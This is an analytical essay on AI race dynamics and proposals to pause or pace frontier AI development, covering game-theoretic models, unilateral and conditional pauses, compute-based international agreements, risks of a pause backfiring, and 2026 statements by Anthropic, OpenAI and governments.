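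When trust is moderate, monitoring that detects a stop somewhat faster gives a firm more reason to wait for its rival to stop first, which can prevent the outcome in which both stop immediately. Stopping becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. A weak inspection regime might therefore be worse than none, although this result comes from one model and nobody has tested it.

The firms in this model count only their own profits, so even the 10-month stop could be far too late for everyone else. In the model, the hazard also depends only on how advanced the technology is, so research during a stop could not make it safe to continue. If a pause did make later progress safer, firms would have another reason to join one.

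### When the catastrophe drops out of the calculation

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes almost everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on how long they wait to deploy.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let p be the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe, D the loss to each player if it does, V the winner's prize and S what the loser gets. Going first is worth (1 − p)V − pD. Letting the rival go first is worth (1 − p)S − pD. The difference is

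(1 − p)(V − S),

and D has dropped out. If p is 50 percent, V is 100, S is 0 and D is 300, going first is worth −100 and going second is worth −150. Both players race to deploy something that each expects to make them worse off than if nobody deployed it. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The algebra is right, but it compares only going first with going second. If the rival would hold back as long as you do, the alternative to −100 is 0, and the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate whatever you do. An earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which Tan discusses, covers the situation before a race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage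 of being first.

The cancellation also holds only if the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. In Carlsmith's example, that risk differs by ten percentage points. If your rivals are more careful than you, a larger catastrophe gives you a stronger reason to let them deploy first.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the winner share the prize, for example through a binding promise to distribute windfall profits. If S were as large as V, nobody would gain by going first. The other is to make the player who causes a catastrophe liable for it. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, the full loss to both players, would eliminate the suicide region. Tan accepts that nobody could collect after an extinction, but argues that the threat would still deter unsafe deployment because a developer can't tell in advance how bad a failure would be. This might work for companies that fear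 smaller accidents, but it is much less convincing between countries, since no court could make a great power pay.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the reward for winning will remain. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an early test of this prediction. Fortune (2026) reported widespread alarm inside and outside the laboratories, and said the laboratories wanted the government to step in. The attack was also one of Amodei's two stated reasons for supporting a slower pace. It therefore changed what people in the industry asked for, but its effect on the speed of development is much harder to see.

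### What one company can do alone

A company that is ahead can use its lead to slow down and work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". The company doesn't need anyone else's agreement, but the slowdown can't last longer than the lead. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month to use this way.

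At the pace of research in the running example, three extra months would lower the risk at launch from 20 to 19.5 percent. That would save about 43 million lives in expectation, while about 15 million people would die during the wait. The wait would be worthwhile, but nearly all the danger would remain. The strategy looks much better if research speeds up once the dangerous system exists. At the rate Bostrom assumes for the first months of work on the real system, the risk would fall to about 15 percent.

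Someone also has to gain the lead in the first place. Scott Alexander has defended a fallback he calls Plan C, in case governments don't agree to a pause. Under this plan, the companies most concerned about alignment would get as far ahead as possible, coordinate a pause among themselves at the critical point, and release an aligned AI just before their rivals caught up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to racing to dominate the world, whatever the motive. Every company can believe it is the responsible one, and if they all speed up for that reason, the danger comes sooner and no company gains much of a lead.

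Alexander replied that this isn't his first choice. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him ranking a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. He disagrees with people who want companies to stop whether or not anyone follows, a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, unconditionally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is less absolute. He accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, so fallback plans matter, but he expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to improve the odds even without one.

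Whether stopping alone reduces the danger depends on which developers remain. In Carlsmith's example, leaving the race to a less careful rival raises the risk from 50 to 60 percent. But if each extra competitor adds a separate chance of disaster, leaving lowers the total risk. A company that stops can also move its staff to safety research and publish the results, which would help whoever remains. Some people will think that building something that may kill everyone is wrong whatever the effect on risk, even if a worse developer would otherwise build it. That principle can justify an engineer's resignation, but it is less useful to a government deciding which developers to allow.

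A company has options besides racing and quitting. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which a company stops capabilities research, says so publicly, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that suits everyone.

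Such a trial can be worthwhile even if your rival probably won't follow. Suppose you pause, your rival carries on, and you resume with a 40 percent chance of being first instead of 50. In Carlsmith's game, with the values used above, you lose 3 units. If your rival follows, you gain 17.5. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance that your rival follows is above about 15 percent, compared with 46 percent for a pause you couldn't reverse. You also learn something about your rival. Irving admits that companies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were really following, which they aren't used to doing.

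### National rules and international agreements

A national rule removes the need for companies in one country to trust each other. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such rules because solving this kind of problem is one of a state's main functions. Companies could still compete and keep their methods secret. Before each risky step, they would have to show a neutral regulator that it was safe, as makers of aircraft and drugs already do.

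A rule in one country leaves others free to catch up. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and must not waste it. A bigger lead would give the United States more time to work on safety, so Amodei wants strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China. But these controls may persuade China that the United States wants to win rather than slow down. That would make it harder to get both countries to hold back, which would provide more time than any lead.

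Only an international agreement could delay advanced AI by several years. The next table shows what delays of different illustrative lengths would achieve at the pace of research in the running example.

| Kind of delay | Who has to agree | Length | Risk at launch, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader spends its lead | One company | 1 month | 19.8% |
| National rule | One government | 1 year | 18% |
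| International agreement | At least the US and China | 5 years | 11.8% |

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power. The most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could check them. If a country threw the inspectors out, others could threaten to attack its data centres. Carlsmith also mentions the idea of building data centres where they would be easy to hit.

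Better algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate is uncertain, and if the halving time were five months, the first project would need only about 17 months. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need computing power for their experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up. The limits on computing power would therefore have to tighten every year.

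An agreement that lets development resume could also expose secrets to rivals. If the United States asked an international body to approve its next system, the body could judge the system's safety only by examining how it works. If some of the inspectors came from China, American officials would expect the methods to leak, perhaps to a secret Chinese project. China would have the same worry about American inspectors. An agreement that simply stopped all development wouldn't require countries to share these secrets, but it would provide no way for anyone to continue once a system was safe.

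The draft treaty for a worldwide halt relies on the United States and China cooperating. Other proposals rely more on pressure. In 2024 Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues hope that countries will restrain one another through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement Carlsmith considers dangerously unstable. Pressure may work on countries that can't be persuaded, but it also makes war more likely, and a plan that requires winning the race first can't slow the race in the meantime.

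### How a pause could backfire

Even a pause that most countries accept could do harm. Bostrom says it might, among other things, push work to less careful developers or militaries, shift power to the enforcers, provoke a backlash, or become a permanent ban. Belrose and Carlsmith share several of these worries.

**Less careful developers.** Belrose predicts that the researchers who care least about safety would move to countries that hadn't paused, and that others would set up illegal laboratories. This is most likely if a pause covers only some countries or only the companies that already follow rules. It is less likely if the pause covers chips, since researchers who move abroad can't take a data centre with them. Armies are harder to restrain because the governments that would enforce the pause also run them. The Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons and then ran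 a huge secret programme for years, partly because the treaty had no effective means of inspection. An AI agreement that exempted military projects could hide the most dangerous work from everyone able to criticise it.

Carlsmith shares Belrose's fear of tyranny, and his biggest worry about a pause is that it could concentrate power. He doesn't think this worry applies much to ordinary national regulation, since the US agency that certifies aircraft doesn't build any. No neutral regulator exists between countries, so the power to stop others could end up with whoever has the strongest AI and army. Catching every secret research project would also require frightening levels of surveillance. Controls limited to large data centres would be much less intrusive but would work for fewer years.

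A race also concentrates power. If the winner takes nearly everything, as in Tan's model, a single company or government could dominate the rest even if no one pauses. A delay could reduce this risk by giving people time to strengthen courts, parliaments and rival centres of power. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an end date. This would reduce the danger of a pause concentrating power but couldn't remove it, since a government strong enough to enforce a pause might also be strong enough to ignore the end date.

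A clumsy pause could cause a backlash that makes AI safety a partisan issue, without making anyone safer. This is a reason to prepare the rules and inspections in advance, but not necessarily to wait for a disaster, since the public might then demand hasty measures.

One objection is that a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause probably means an "AI winter", because huge investments now drive progress and the money may not come back once investors are scared off. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent stop rather crazy. She compares it to a person on fire who refuses to have the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it.

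In the running example, if the risk at launch starts at 20 percent, a seven-year pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 8 percent. For a one-year pause, the limit is only 2.4 percent, because waiting one year gains so little. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is sixteen years, and it is still worthwhile with a 71 percent chance of a permanent ban. So people who expect a moderate risk have good reason to worry about a permanent ban, but those who expect a very high risk can almost ignore that possibility.

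These figures treat a permanent ban as a loss of more than half the value of a good launch. Grace's argument is also stronger for a short pause than for a long one. Companies would still have their chips and staff after six months, and governments would still want the technology. After twenty years, institutions built to enforce the ban might depend on keeping it.

Carlsmith favors rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to satisfy them, over a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Regulators could relax the standard if secret projects were catching up, since holding back a fairly safe system is pointless when a much more dangerous one is about to appear. This flexibility would make a permanent ban less likely, but it would also give companies a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

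### What companies and governments proposed in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions", according to Fortune (2026). That same week, OpenAI instead wanted democratic governments to set the rules, and wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Both positions let a company continue until somebody else acts. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic offered nuclear missile treaties as a loose model but gave few details. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down.

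*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They describe each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, much as in the racing models. They ask only for an international effort to develop tools for pacing, not for a pause. Judging by the models, such tools would be useful, because neither side can safely hold back if it can't see what the other is doing. The signatures may also help by showing each company how many people at its competitors share the worry.

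Amodei followed in September with a three-step plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

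Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Anthropic's proposal to slow everyone down. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning when it made the proposal. A leader has something to gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rules. But the race is dangerous whatever Amodei's motives are.

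Governments have done less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators across the industry. During a state visit in September, the United States also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China's participation shows some willingness to cooperate on safety, but not to slow down, and a hotline can't verify that a laboratory has stopped training. The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow. It wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next big advance, and a body with wider membership to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

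On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Because the limits would rise over time, the proposal is close to the repeated approval that Carlsmith prefers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

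Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, because this can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. An agreement based on a poor measure could therefore change how companies advance without slowing them much. Still, the two leading American competitors were now arguing about how to measure a limit, and Anthropic had published figures that OpenAI could compare with its own.

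### Has anyone slowed down?

Anthropic has delayed pretraining slightly, mainly to protect its next model from theft and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, while the AI Futures Project expected the delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Both could be right, since a delay can set the company back without slowing AI as a whole very much.

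Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment. He proposes that a law binding every company start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models separate Anthropic from an AI that it can't stop, the voluntary rule delays that AI by at most 84 days. A legal wait of 90 days would delay it by about a year and a half on the same assumptions, or less if companies used the time to stockpile improvements.

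The gap between 14 and 90 days roughly measures how much competition matters to Anthropic. Altman and Musk welcomed the idea of pacing, but neither OpenAI nor SpaceX appears to have announced a comparable delay. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Competitors can't yet tell what evidence would persuade Anthropic of that, so they can't easily promise to stop on the same terms.
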